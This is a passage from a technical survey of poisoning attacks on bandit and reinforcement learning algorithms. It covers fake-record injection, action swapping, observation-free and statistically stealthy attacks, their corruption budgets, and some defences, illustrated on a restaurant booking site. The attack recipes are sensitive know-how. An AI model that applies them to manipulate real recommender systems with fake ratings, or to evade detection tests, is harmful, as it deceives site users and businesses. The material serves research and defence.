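UCB's bonus for A is at most 3σ√(ln t), so it can no longer close the gap once eⁿ reaches √(ln t), which happens when n reaches ½ ln ln t. For a million rounds, this is 1.3, so UCB chooses A at most twice. For 10¹⁰⁰ rounds, the limit is three. The margin required at the last of these choices is of order σ√(ln T), and so is the total corruption, apart from the gap itself and log log factors.

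Zuo also proves that no attack on UCB can do much better. Consider the last round in which UCB chooses the target B. By then B has a long record and almost no bonus, so A's average plus its bonus has to be below B's average. If A has n records, the attacker must have lowered their average by about Δ + 3σ√(ln T/n). The total change is n times that, or

nΔ + 3σ√(n ln T)

This is smallest when n is 1, so the attack that needs the least total corruption makes one large change at the start instead of many small ones. After allowing for sampling error, Zuo's theorem gives a minimum total corruption of about Δ + 0.22σ√(ln T) for long enough horizons. If the attacker uses less, then with probability 0.9 UCB will choose A in more than 1/26 of the rounds.

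Zuo's paper also simulates attacks on Thompson sampling, a randomised algorithm. In each round, the algorithm draws a value for every arm from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average, with variance 1/n, and chooses the arm with the highest draw. The table gives the average attack costs over a million rounds with two arms.

| σ | Gap | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
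|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

When the gap rises from 1 to 2 at σ = 0.1, the cost of Jun and colleagues' attack rises by about 118, whereas the cost of each of Zuo's two attacks rises by only about 1. The attacker has to cover the extra gap each time the learner chooses A, so these differences suggest that the learner chose A about 118 times under Jun and colleagues' attack and about once under each of Zuo's. The 118 is close to the limit of 126 calculated above for a margin equal to σ. With a margin of 1.1, the older attack would have cost at most about 9, so a good part of Zuo's advantage comes from the larger margin.

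### Why exploration that ignores the record costs more to attack

Zuo proves that the total corruption needed against epsilon-greedy with exploration rate cK/t grows like log T. With two arms, if the attacker's total corruption is less than cΔ ln T/6, the learner chooses the better arm, A, in more than a quarter of the rounds with probability at least 0.8. This is because epsilon-greedy tries A at random about c ln T times, however low A's observed rewards are. Each of these trials adds a true reward that is on average Δ higher than that of the target arm, B, and the attacker has to cancel this advantage. One large change at the start can offset these rewards in advance, but it does not stop the learner from trying A.

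UCB uses a fixed rule to choose actions from the record, so an attacker can calculate how low A's average must be for UCB not to return to A before round T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020), an early version of the same work, suggested that UCB was perhaps easier to exploit than randomised algorithms such as epsilon-greedy. The later results on Thompson sampling show that randomness alone doesn't make a learner harder to exploit. An attacker can't predict Thompson sampling's choices with certainty, but the attack also needs total corruption of order √(log T), with a matching lower bound.

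Thompson sampling's draws are random but centred on the averages. After a single record, a draw for A has a standard deviation of 1. For a million rounds, √(2 ln T) is about 5.3, and a normal draw exceeds its mean by that many standard deviations less than once in a million times. If the attacker pushes A's average a little further than that below B's, the learner is unlikely to choose A at any point in the run. The attacker can therefore suppress exploration by changing the record, as it can with UCB, but it cannot suppress epsilon-greedy's random choices.

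The difference between log T and √(log T) is modest at realistic horizons, though. For a million rounds, log T is 13.8 and √(log T) is 3.7, and the constants in front of them can easily matter more. With two arms and an exploration rate of 1/t, epsilon-greedy chooses A only about seven times in a million rounds under attack. At a gap of 1 and σ = 0.1, the attack then requires total corruption of a little over 7, compared with 2.4 for UCB and 13.9 for Thompson sampling.

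### When the attacker doesn't know the algorithm

All of these attacks except the oracle's are designed for a particular learner. Liu and Shroff propose one that needs neither the means nor the algorithm, which they call ACE, for adaptive attack by constant estimation. The attacker keeps its own record of the rewards before it alters them. When the learner chooses A, it subtracts

max{0, true average of A − true average of B + β(A's count) + β(B's count)}

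The two error margins make this an upper estimate of A's lead, so A's altered rewards have a mean below B's with high probability. With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 1, the change is about 1.6 when each arm has one reward and about 1.05 when A has a hundred and B has many more. The change approaches the gap as the estimates improve. Liu and Shroff prove that, for any learner with regret of order log T, the attack succeeds while changing the rewards by a total of order log T.

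In a comparison over 100,000 rounds, ACE needed slightly more corruption than Jun and colleagues' attacks against epsilon-greedy and much more against UCB, probably because ACE's margin shrinks as A's record grows, so A stays close enough for UCB to keep trying it. ACE also needed more corruption against UCB than against Thompson sampling, whereas in Zuo's low-noise simulations UCB took less corruption to attack than Thompson sampling did. The ranking of learners by vulnerability therefore depends on what the attacker knows.

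*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that an attacker can exploit the guarantees of learners such as EXP3, even though those guarantees assume nothing about the rewards and so already allow for an adversary. The paper considers any learner whose regret is of order T^α, with ½ ≤ α < 1 (α is ½ for EXP3). The attacker knows α but not the algorithm, and must keep the altered losses between 0 and 1.

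If the target's loss is always at least ρ below the maximum of 1, the attacker can record a loss of 1 whenever the learner chooses another arm and leave the target's losses unchanged. The learner observes only the loss of the arm it chose, so it behaves as if every other arm really had a loss of 1. Its regret bound, of order T^α, holds for any losses, including these. Each choice of another arm adds at least ρ to this regret, so the learner makes at most order T^α/ρ such choices. The attacker changes the loss by at most 1 each time, so the total change to the losses is also at most order T^α/ρ.

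Ma and Zhou tested this on EXP3 with two arms whose losses were always 0.5 and 0. Over a million rounds, the attack raised the share in which EXP3 chose the worse arm from 1.5% to 98.5%, using a total corruption of 14,500. This is thousands of times what Zuo's attack on UCB used over the same number of rounds. The settings differ, but the main reason is that EXP3 takes much longer to stop choosing an inferior arm. Ma and Zhou point out that a learner with a better regret rate takes less corruption to attack.

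If the target's loss is already 1, the attacker cannot make any other arm look worse, so Ma and Zhou's attack also lowers the target's loss slightly. Against EXP3, the best choice is to cap the target's loss at 1 − t^(−1/4) in round t, a reduction of only 0.03 by the millionth round. The attacker makes this reduction in almost every round, though, so the total corruption grows like T^(3/4), or like T^((1+α)/2) for a general learner. In a test where the target's loss was always 1 and the other arm's was always 0, EXP3 chose the target in 92.4% of a million rounds, compared with 0.8% without the attack. The total corruption was 114,000.

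They also prove that any attack that works without knowing the algorithm needs total corruption of at least order T^α against some learner. Their example is EXP3 with a learning rate η of order T^(−α), which abandons an arm only after its observed losses total order 1/η, or T^α. If the arm's true losses are all zero, the attacker has to add all of that loss. This lower bound matches the total corruption used by the simple attack. When the target's loss can be 1, a gap remains between T^α and T^((1+α)/2).

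A guarantee of low regret doesn't rule out a successful attack on these learners. Suppose one arm's loss is always 1 and the other's is always 1 − 1/√T. Choosing the worse arm in every round produces a regret of only √T, which a no-regret learner may well have. A seller whose product is the worse arm would still gain a great deal from having it shown every time. Ma and Zhou also attacked a robust version of EXP3 by Yang and colleagues, using the example with losses of 0.5 and 0. The algorithm chose the target in 98.3% of a million rounds when configured for a corruption budget of √T, and in 63.2% when configured for T^0.9.

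### What these attacks assume

In all the round-by-round attacks, the attacker can alter the reward in every round, which Zeng and colleagues consider unrealistic in their work on fake data. The attacker also needs far less corruption if present from the start. By Zuo's formula, overcoming n records of A takes about nΔ + 3σ√(n ln T) of corruption. With a gap Δ of 1 and σ = 0.1, this is about 2.1 for a single record, but about 1,035 if the attacker arrives after UCB has collected a thousand honest rewards from A.

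In the attacks of Jun and colleagues, Liu and Shroff, and Zuo, the attacker can also change a reward by any amount. To keep UCB away from A for a million rounds after A is shown once, the attacker has to record a reward of around −1.1, although A's true rewards are close to 1 and B's are close to 0. A site that accepts only ratings between 0 and 1 would never record such a value. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded rewards need a separate analysis.

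*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves that if all recorded rewards lie between 0 and 1, UCB chooses every arm at least ln(t/2) times by round t, whatever those rewards are. With two arms, this bound holds from about round 13,000. By round one million, UCB has therefore chosen arm A more than 13 times, compared with at most two under Zuo's attack. It follows that an attack on UCB must change these bounded rewards by a total of at least order log T, so the attacker can no longer reduce that total by making a few very large changes.

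Even with this limit, the attack needs little corruption. Rangi and colleagues show that order log T is also enough, using an attacker who sets the reward of every non-target arm to zero and doesn't need to know the means or the algorithm. On the booking site, roughly 110 visitors in a million rounds still see A, and 80% of them would have booked, so the attacker erases around 88 bookings.

This attack relies on the target's mean reward, μ, being clearly above zero. The budget it needs against UCB grows like 1/μ², because the smaller μ is, the longer UCB takes to distinguish the target from an arm whose reward is always zero. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) proves that when attackers insert fake records before the learner starts, the lowest-budget attack on UCB must also raise the target's rewards if the target's mean is close to the minimum.

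## What can an attacker do with only fake feedback or limited access?

Most attacks on UCB that need little corruption require changing genuine ratings. Attackers with less access can still steer UCB, usually with corruption that grows only like log T. However, they can't promote every target, and some of their attacks are easy to detect.

### Adding fake records

In the fake data injection model of Zeng and colleagues, the attacker can only add fake records to the genuine ones. It can add a batch in any round and for any arm, but each fake reward must be within the site's valid range. The learner treats each fake record like a real one, so the record changes the arm's average, raises its count and advances the round counter by one. A successful attack must keep both the number of fake records and their total deviation growing more slowly than T.

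A fake zero for restaurant A lowers A's average. It also raises A's count, which shrinks the bonus that UCB adds for uncertainty. The suppression lemma gives the number of rounds for which the two effects keep A off the page. Suppose that

average of A ≤ average of B − 2β(number of B's ratings) − 3σg

where β is the error margin from the attacks of Jun and colleagues, doubled for the same reason as there, and g is a positive number that the attacker picks. If A has n records, then with probability at least 1 − δ UCB will not choose A again before round

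exp(g²n)

While UCB doesn't choose A, A's average stays fixed and only its bonus, 3σ√(ln t/n), grows. A can catch up with B only once this bonus exceeds 3σg, which requires ln t to exceed g²n. With g = 0.5, n = 40 records keep UCB from choosing A until about round 22,000, and 56 records until about round 1.2 million.

The one-batch attack waits until A has ln T/g² records, then adds enough copies of the lowest valid reward to satisfy the lemma. Suppose a site's trial period produced 56 ratings of A averaging 0.8 and 50 ratings of B averaging 0.5, with σ = 0.1 and g = 0.5. A's average must fall to 0.207, which takes 160 fake zeros, for a total deviation of 128. This is more than the attack needs, because the fake records also raise A's count, in this case to 216. If the calculation accounts for that increase, 110 fake zeros would be enough for a million rounds.

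The lowest valid reward matters a great deal. If the site's lowest rating were 0.1, the same attack would take 309 records, and if it were 0.21, no number of records would bring A's average down to 0.207. The general guarantee requires the lowest valid reward to be at most

μ − 3β(1) − 3σg

where μ is the target's true mean. In this example, that is about −0.59, so the guarantee does not cover a site with ratings from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues point out that the condition can be relaxed to one that only has to hold when the attacker adds the batch. An attacker who waits for B to collect more genuine ratings can therefore succeed, as in the example.

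A sudden burst of bad reviews may look suspicious, so the periodic attack adds at most f records at a time and then pauses. Each pause is short enough that A's bonus can't grow enough to bring A back before the next batch. The total number of records is no higher than in the one-batch attack, of order log T for each rival arm. But this works only if the first batch takes A's average below B's lower estimate. Adding five zeros to A's 56 ratings would lower its average only to 0.73, and UCB would keep showing A and collecting genuine ratings. In this example, the first batch would need about 70 zeros.

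Both attacks worked well in experiments. With film ratings from the MovieLens data set, UCB chose the target in 99.68% of rounds. In a synthetic test with ten arms and a million rounds, Thompson sampling chose the worst arm in 99.99% of rounds after an average of 17.65 fake records. That is about two for each rival arm, alongside about 14 genuine ones. Two fake records can stop the learner from choosing such an arm for a million rounds only if their values are around −10, far below the arms' true means of 0.45 to 0.9. The result therefore doesn't show that two fake reviews per rival would be enough on a real rating scale.

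### Poisoning the log before the learner starts

Many sites give a learner a "warm start" by starting it from old records. Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can add valid records to this log but has no access once the learner is running. If the target's mean is clearly above the lowest reward, the attacker needs on the order of K log T records for K options and T rounds, and all but one of these are bad ratings for the target's rivals. With two restaurants, a million rounds, σ = 0.5 and a target mean known to be 0.5, the attacker needs about 125 fake zeros.

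A target near the lowest reward needs praise as well, and genuine ratings dilute the praise for the rest of the run. If the target's true mean is 0, keeping its average at a height ρ through T rounds takes about ρT fake ratings of 1. Each rival must also have a bonus below ρ, which takes 9σ² ln T/ρ² records. The total is

ρT + 9σ²(K − 1) ln T/ρ²

For the two restaurants, the best height is about 0.04, and the attacker needs about 39,600 good ratings for the target and 19,800 bad ones for its rival. The same 2:1 split applies to UCB whenever the target is this close to the lowest reward. Raising ρ by 1% increases the number of good ratings needed by 1% and reduces the number of bad ones by about 2%, so the total is smallest when there are twice as many good ratings as bad. Against epsilon-greedy, the number of bad ratings needed falls only like 1/ρ, so the attack uses equal numbers of good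 and bad ratings.

The total number of fake records grows like T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3), and Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack that keeps UCB on such a target in every round can do better, even in the leading constant. They tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens, counting a rating of four or more as a success. The target was a film with 11 successes in 669 ratings, and UCB chose it in every round after deployment. By their formula, keeping UCB on the target for a million rounds takes about 125,000 fake records, which a site would probably notice. The analysis also assumes that the genuine log is small (five ratings per film in the experiment) and that the learner gives old and new records equal weight.

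### Changing the action instead of the reward

*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studies an attacker who can't change the rewards but can swap the learner's chosen arm for another. Suppose a third restaurant, C, has a mean of 0.2. Whenever the site chooses A, the attacker shows the visitor C instead, so A's recorded average drifts towards 0.2 and B, with a mean of 0.5, ends up with the highest recorded average. The attack is measured by the number of swaps.

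An attacker who doesn't know the arms' mean rewards has to find the worst arm first, which is itself a bandit problem. Liu and Lai's attacker records which arms visitors actually saw. When the learner chooses a non-target arm, the attacker substitutes the arm whose average reward minus error margin is lowest. This rule is UCB in reverse, so it makes only on the order of log T swaps to arms that aren't the worst. The total number of swaps also grows like log T, with a larger constant when the target is only slightly better than the worst arm. In simulations with ten arms and ten million rounds, UCB chose the second-worst arm almost all the time.

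If the target is the worst arm, swapping cannot make any rival look worse than it. On a site with only A and B, where B is the worse option, the attacker therefore can't promote B by making A look worse. It could make B look better by showing A whenever the site chooses B, but it would have to do this for most of the run. Liu and Lai prove that with on the order of log T swaps, an attacker can't keep UCB's choices of other arms below order T^α, for α less than 9/(64K). This bound is weak at practical horizons, since T^α is less than 1.3 with ten arms and ten million rounds.

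Liu and Lai also propose a defence for a learner that knows an upper limit A on the number of swaps. The learner tries each arm 2A times and then adds to each UCB index the largest shift that A swaps could have caused. Its regret is of order log T or A, whichever is larger. In a simulation with 2,000 swaps and a limit of 3,000, it did almost as well as UCB did without an attack.

### Attacking without seeing the learner

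All of the attacks so far use the learner's record or its current choice. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, show that a weak adversary can do without both. Their attacker corrupts only the opening rounds, in two phases:

1. For C₁ rounds, it sets the rewards of all arms to 0.
2. For C₂ rounds, it sets the target's reward to 1 and all others to 0.

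After that, it does nothing. Giving the target zeros in the first phase makes all arms seem equally bad, so the learner keeps trying all of them. If only A's rewards were 0, the learner would soon drop A, leaving it with so few ratings that a few honest ones could later bring its average back up.

Xu and colleagues tested this attack on two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8 over 50,000 rounds. Against UCB, they corrupted 34 rounds in the first phase and 66 in the second. Their UCB uses a bonus of √(ln T/n), which doesn't grow over time. After the first phase, each arm has about 17 zeros, so the better arm's index is √(10.8/17), or 0.798. The second phase raises the average of the target, the worse arm, to about 0.8. This is its true mean, so honest rewards keep its index just above 0.798. As a result, UCB almost never returned to the better arm. The same 100 corrupted rounds worked against Thompson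 sampling, while epsilon-greedy took 300.

If the target arm has mean μ, the better arm must receive at least ln T/μ² zero rewards before its bonus falls below μ. With K arms, the attacker therefore has to corrupt on the order of K log T/μ² rounds. An attacker that doesn't know μ can estimate it from the true rewards during the first phase without changing this order.

Xu and colleagues trace the weakness to learners they call mean-based, which use only each arm's average reward and pull count. For any such learner with low regret on honest data, there is a problem where corrupting o(T) rounds causes regret proportional to T. This attack fails against EXP3, which isn't mean-based, because its regret bound holds for any rewards and o(T) corrupted rounds can add only o(T) to its clean regret.

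### Passing a statistical test

These attacks leave traces that a learner can test for. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a test that runs alongside the learner's algorithm. After each round, the learner computes an interval that extends β(n) on either side of each arm's average reward. If the rewards are uncorrupted, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval from every round contains its arm's true mean. The learner raises an alarm when the intervals for any one arm no longer have a point in common, so the probability of a false alarm is at most δ.

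The attack by Jun and colleagues changes each reward by a different amount, and in simulations with 10 and 30 arms the test usually detected it early. The test would also detect the one-batch attack on the restaurants, after about a dozen of the 160 fake zeros. It would eventually detect the observation-free attack too, because the target's record starts with a run of zeros and later averages 0.8.

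Subtracting the same amount from every reward of an arm, starting with its first, passes the test, because the record looks like that of a steady arm with a lower mean. The stealthy attack of Wang and colleagues does this to every non-target arm except the one the learner tries first. The attacker uses that arm's first reward as a reference for the others, so it leaves this reward alone. From then on, it can lower the arm's average to

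first reward − β(1) − β(n)

and no further. As n grows, β(n) shrinks to zero, so the attack on UCB can work only if the first reward exceeds the target's mean by less than β(1).

For two restaurants with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β(1) is 0.312. Suppose the site tries A first and B's mean rating is 0.5. If A's first rating is 0.7, the attack limits A to about 100 showings in a million rounds. If it is 0.8, the limit is about 8,100, and if it is 0.85, no stealthy attack on UCB can succeed with little corruption. The same threshold applies to epsilon-greedy, but not to every learner. Wang and colleagues construct a randomised algorithm with regret of order log T that a stealthy attacker can almost always control.

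### What each limit costs the attacker

Against UCB, the attacker needs a budget above order log T only when it is confined to the old log and the target is close to the lowest reward. The other limits mainly restrict which targets are possible and when the attacker must act.

| Limit on the attacker | Cost against UCB | What the attack depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Only adds valid records | Order log T records per rival arm | A target well above the lowest valid reward |
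| Only adds to the old log | Order K log T records, or T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3) for a target near the lowest reward | A small genuine log that the learner fully trusts |
| Only swaps actions | Order log T swaps | An arm worse than the target |
| Doesn't see the learner | Order K log T/μ² corrupted rounds | Control of all arms' rewards from the first round |
| Must pass the test | Total change of order log T | A low enough first reward from the first arm tried |

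## When is no cheap attack possible?

UCB keeps a separate record for each arm, so an attacker can make restaurant A look worse without changing the learner's estimate of B. Many learners pool their data across arms. A booking site with thousands of restaurants might estimate how much visitors value price, distance and service, then use those estimates to predict the reward from every restaurant. A false rating for one restaurant then shifts the predictions for others, and in some cases the attacker cannot promote its target without corrupting a lot of feedback.

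In *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) study this problem for an adversary who can change a reward by any amount. They call an environment attackable for a given target arm if, for every no-regret learner, some attack gets the target chosen in T − o(T) rounds while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T. An environment is therefore unattackable if even one no-regret learner withstands every attack within that limit, though other learners in the same environment may still be easy to steer.

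### Three arms that share a parameter

In a linear bandit, all arms share the same weights, θ, which turn an arm's features into its mean reward and which the learner has to estimate. Wang and colleagues give an example with three arms, two features and true weights of (1, 1). Suppose the arms are restaurants that a site can show, and the features are the spiciness of the food and the quality of service, in that order. The attacker wants the site to show the first restaurant.

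| Restaurant | Features | True mean reward | Predicted reward if the weights are (α, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Spicy rival | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + α |
| Mild rival | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − α |

The learner is LinUCB, a version of UCB for linear bandits. It estimates the weights by regression, predicts each arm's reward and adds a bonus for uncertainty. If an attack succeeded with little corruption, nearly all of LinUCB's data would be genuine rewards from the target, which average 1. The target's reward depends only on service, so LinUCB would estimate that weight at about 1. The attacker could still distort α, the weight on spiciness, but lowering it to make the spicy rival look worse would make the mild rival look better by the same amount. The predictions for the two rivals therefore always add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, while the target's is 1.

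Making both rivals look bad at once doesn't help either. Suppose the attacker records a reward of 0 whenever the site shows a rival, and the site shows the two rivals equally often. These zeros lower the regression's weight on service, which lowers the target's prediction too. The target's prediction is always half of each rival's, so the target can come first only if the weight on service is negative. The learner then predicts a negative reward for the target. To maintain that prediction, the attacker would have to outweigh the target's genuine rewards, and the total corruption needed would be proportional to the number of times the site shows the target.

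Without the mild rival, the attack becomes easy. The attacker picks false weights of (−2, 1), which leave the target's reward at 1 and make the spicy restaurant's 0. The attacker then lowers the spicy restaurant's rewards by 3 on average, and LinUCB settles on the target.

The three-arm example is unattackable only if the learner uses the features, and only for the original target. Ordinary UCB ignores the features and treats the restaurants as unrelated, so the oracle attack of Jun and colleagues would still promote the target with total corruption of order log T. Even when the learner uses the features, the attacker can promote the mild rival instead, because false weights of (−1, 0) give it a reward of 1, compared with 0 for the original target and −1 for the spicy restaurant. The mild rival's true reward is no higher than the original target's, so an attacker who only wants to cause losses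 can do just as much damage by promoting it.

### A test for any linear bandit

Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into an optimisation problem that decides whether any given target is attackable. Write x for the target's features, a for another arm's features, θ for the true weights and θ′ for the false weights that the attacker wants the learner to believe. The problem is to choose θ′ so as to

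maximise ε, subject to

1. x·θ′ ≥ ε + a·θ′ for every other arm a
2. x·θ′ = x·θ
3. ‖θ′‖ ≤ 1

The first constraint makes the target's mean reward at least ε higher than that of every other arm. The second keeps the target's mean reward at its true value, so the attacker never has to alter the reward when the learner chooses the target. The third limits the length of θ′, keeping the false rewards on the same scale as the real ones. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve efficiently. The environment is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε, written ε*, is positive.

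In the three-arm example, the second constraint fixes the weight on service at 1. The target's lead is then −1 − |α|, which is at best −1, so the environment is unattackable. (The example's vectors have to be scaled down to fit the length limits in the theorem, but this doesn't change which targets are attackable.)

An environment can also be attackable by only a small margin. If the mild rival's features were (−0.9, 0), the target would come first only for values of α between about −1.11 and −1, and its largest possible lead would be 0.053. An attacker who didn't know the true weights would be unlikely to guess a value in that range. The attack also needs more corruption when ε* is small, as the oracle attack does when its margin is small.

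The proof that a positive ε* makes the environment attackable extends the oracle attack. Whenever the learner chooses an arm a other than the target, the attacker replaces its reward with a·θ′ plus random noise. All the rewards then look as if they came from an environment with weights θ′, in which the target leads by at least ε*. As before, a learner with regret R chooses other arms at most R/ε* times, and the attacker changes the reward by a bounded amount each time.

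For the other direction, Wang and colleagues suppose that ε* is zero or negative and that a cheap attack on LinUCB succeeds anyway. They derive a contradiction in four steps:

1. LinUCB has chosen the target in nearly all of the T rounds. A total corruption of C can shift its prediction for the target by only about C/T, which shrinks to zero, as does the sampling error.
2. The target's bonus is of order √(log T/T). The other arms share only o(T) observations, so their bonuses are larger.
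3. Whenever LinUCB still chooses the target, the target's prediction must be far enough ahead to make up for its smaller bonus.
4. LinUCB's estimated weights therefore satisfy the program's constraints with a positive ε, which contradicts the assumption.

LinUCB satisfies the length limit if its regularisation, which pulls the estimated weights towards zero, is strong enough. The second step of the proof is the hardest because it has to show that the bonuses of neglected arms stay large, whereas analyses of bandit algorithms usually need to show only that bonuses are small.

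The ordinary bandit is a special case in which every arm has its own feature and weight. The attacker can lower each rival's weight without affecting the target, so every target is attackable. The proof lowers the rivals' rewards by as much as necessary, which assumes that rewards can go that low. If a site has a minimum rating and the target's rating is close to it, the attacker needs a different attack, as earlier results on bounded rewards showed.

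### Attacking without knowing the weights

An attacker who doesn't know the true weights can't check the second constraint directly. Wang and colleagues propose a two-stage attack for this case. In the first stage, the attacker replaces the rewards of all arms with those of an invented environment in which the target is best. The learner then mostly chooses the target, and the attacker sees the target's true rewards before replacing them. The attacker uses the average of these true rewards to solve the program. If the estimated ε* is positive, the attacker starts the second stage, altering only the other arms' rewards, apart from one large correction to the target's rewards to offset the false ones from the first stage.

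A longer first stage gives a better estimate but requires more corruption. Against LinUCB, the best length is of order √T and the total corruption is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000. Against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to withstand corruption, the total rises to order T^(4/5), or about 63,000 for a million rounds. In simulations with 30 arms, ten features and 10,000 rounds, the attack succeeded against both algorithms. The simulations used only environments that the program had classified as attackable, so they didn't test whether attacks fail in unattackable environments in practice.

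The learner might also notice the attack, since the rewards follow a different pattern in each stage. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker can steer a learner that checks for such changes, and whether a single attack can work against every no-regret learner when the attacker has to estimate the weights.

In a combinatorial bandit, the learner chooses a set of basic arms in each round, such as the roads that make up a route. Two routes can share a road, so false feedback about one may affect the estimate of the other. Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for the attackability of these bandits. They find that an attacker who knows the environment may be able to succeed on a small budget where one who has to learn it cannot. They conclude that no general attack strategy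 works on every combinatorial bandit, and they support their theory with experiments on shortest paths, spanning trees, coverage problems and online ranking.

### When actions have consequences

In reinforcement learning, an action affects both the learner's immediate reward and the situation, or state, it faces next. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. Many algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for each step it is delayed, so with γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 90% as much if it arrives one step later. To change the learner's policy, an attacker has to make the target action's Q-value the highest, and Q-values depend on future rewards as well as the current one.

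*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) limits how much the attacker can change each reward, rather than the total change over all rounds. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after each step. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random.

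A chain of five states illustrates the problem. The learner can move left or right. Each move reduces the learner's total reward by 0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end adds 1. If the learner moves left at the left-hand end, it hits a wall and stays where it is. The best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the learner to keep hitting the wall.

With γ = 0.9, moving right from the left-hand end has a Q-value of 0.3851. Moving left wastes a step, so its Q-value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3851, or 0.2466. The attacker has to reverse this difference of 0.1385. If it adds the largest permitted change, or cap, to every reward, a Q-value rises by

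cap × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = cap/(1 − γ)

which is ten times the cap. Even if the attacker could raise one Q-value by that much and lower the other by the same amount, it could reverse a difference of only 20 times the cap. A cap below 0.1385/20, or about 0.0069, therefore makes the attack impossible, however long it lasts. Zhang and colleagues derive four thresholds:

| Threshold for the cap | Formula | Value in the chain |
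|---|---|---|
| Below this, the learner ends up with the best policy | (1 − γ)/2 × smallest lead of a best action over the second best | 0.0069 |
| Below this, the attacker can't maintain its target policy | (1 − γ)/2 × largest lead of a best action over the target action | 0.0069 |
| Above this, an attack that ignores the learner's Q-values works | (1 + γ)/2 × largest lead of another action over the target action | 0.132 |
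| Above this, an attack that adapts to the Q-values works quickly | No formula; found by simulation | 1 |

The second and third thresholds are far apart, and the true limit lies between them. In simulations, attacks still worked with a cap of 0.1, which is below the third threshold. As a defence, the formulas suggest designing rewards so that the best action in each state is much better than the others.

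An attack is much faster when it adapts to the learner's Q-values. With a cap of 0.2, the non-adaptive attack left the learner's Q-values in the wrong order for an average of 9,430 out of 100,000 steps. With a cap of 1, the adaptive attack reduced this to about 30. The adaptive attacker can use false rewards to lead the learner to the states it targets, while the non-adaptive attacker has to wait for the learner to reach them through random exploration. In the worst case, that wait grows exponentially with the number of states.

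These attacks can be fast and still require a large amount of corruption in total. Zhang and colleagues measure an attack by the number of steps before the target policy takes hold, and they place no limit on total corruption. With a per-step cap of 0.2, their non-adaptive attack works partly by raising the reward for hitting the wall from −0.1 to about 0.035. The attacker has to add this 0.135 every time the learner hits the wall, so total corruption grows in proportion to the length of the run.

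A cheap attack on the chain would have to leave the reward for hitting the wall unchanged. A learner that hits the wall forever expects a total discounted reward of −0.1/(1 − 0.9), or −1, so the attacker would have to lower the rewards on the way to the goal until that trip looks worse than −1. With four moves to the goal, this takes a cap of about 0.40, three times the threshold of 0.132.

### Why changing rewards may not be enough

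The chain attack needs only a small budget when the cap is higher, because the attacker can make the alternative as unattractive as necessary. That may be impossible if rewards have a minimum. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner that runs for T episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker is allowed to interfere only when the learner departs from the target policy, since interfering with the target actions as well would make the required budget proportional to T.

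Suppose a booking site chooses whether to send each visitor to its Thai page or its Italian page. The visitor's click earns a reward of 0.1, and the page then shows a restaurant, which earns 0.2 on the Thai page and 0.9 on the Italian page. The attacker wants daytime visitors to see the Thai page and evening visitors the Italian page. The table shows what the attacker can achieve by interfering whenever the site sends a daytime visitor to the Italian page.

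| Interference | Apparent value of the Italian page | Value of the Thai page |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Record 0 for the click | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Show the Thai page instead | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Show the Thai page and record 0 for the click | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Record −0.7 for the click, if the site allows it | −0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2 | 0.3 |

Changing only the click's reward fails because the learner's reward estimate for the Italian restaurant is still 0.9. The attacker could falsify that reward for the few daytime visitors who reach the restaurant's page, but the learner keeps one record of the page for all visitors, and genuine rewards from evening visitors would outweigh the false ones. Swapping the page alone also fails because it only makes the two choices look equal. Changing the click's reward and swapping the page together make the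 Thai page look better by 0.1.

Rangi and colleagues prove that for some environments and target policies, an attacker with bounded rewards can't succeed by changing rewards alone, and that the same is true of changing actions alone. Changing both always works. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and its reward with 0. The learner then moves to the same next state as it would have under the target policy, so the only difference it sees is a reward of 0 instead of the target action's reward. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment.

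If the learner's regret without an attack is of order √T, the attack needs total corruption of order √T divided by the smallest mean reward that any target action earns. On the booking site, that reward is 0.1, so the learner departs from the target policy up to ten times as often as it would if the reward were 1. Rangi and colleagues also show that no attack whose total corruption grows more slowly than √T can work against every such learner, because at least one corruption-robust algorithm withstands it. If rewards have no minimum, the attacker can succeed by changing rewards alone, again with total corruption of order √T.

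### A test for reinforcement learning

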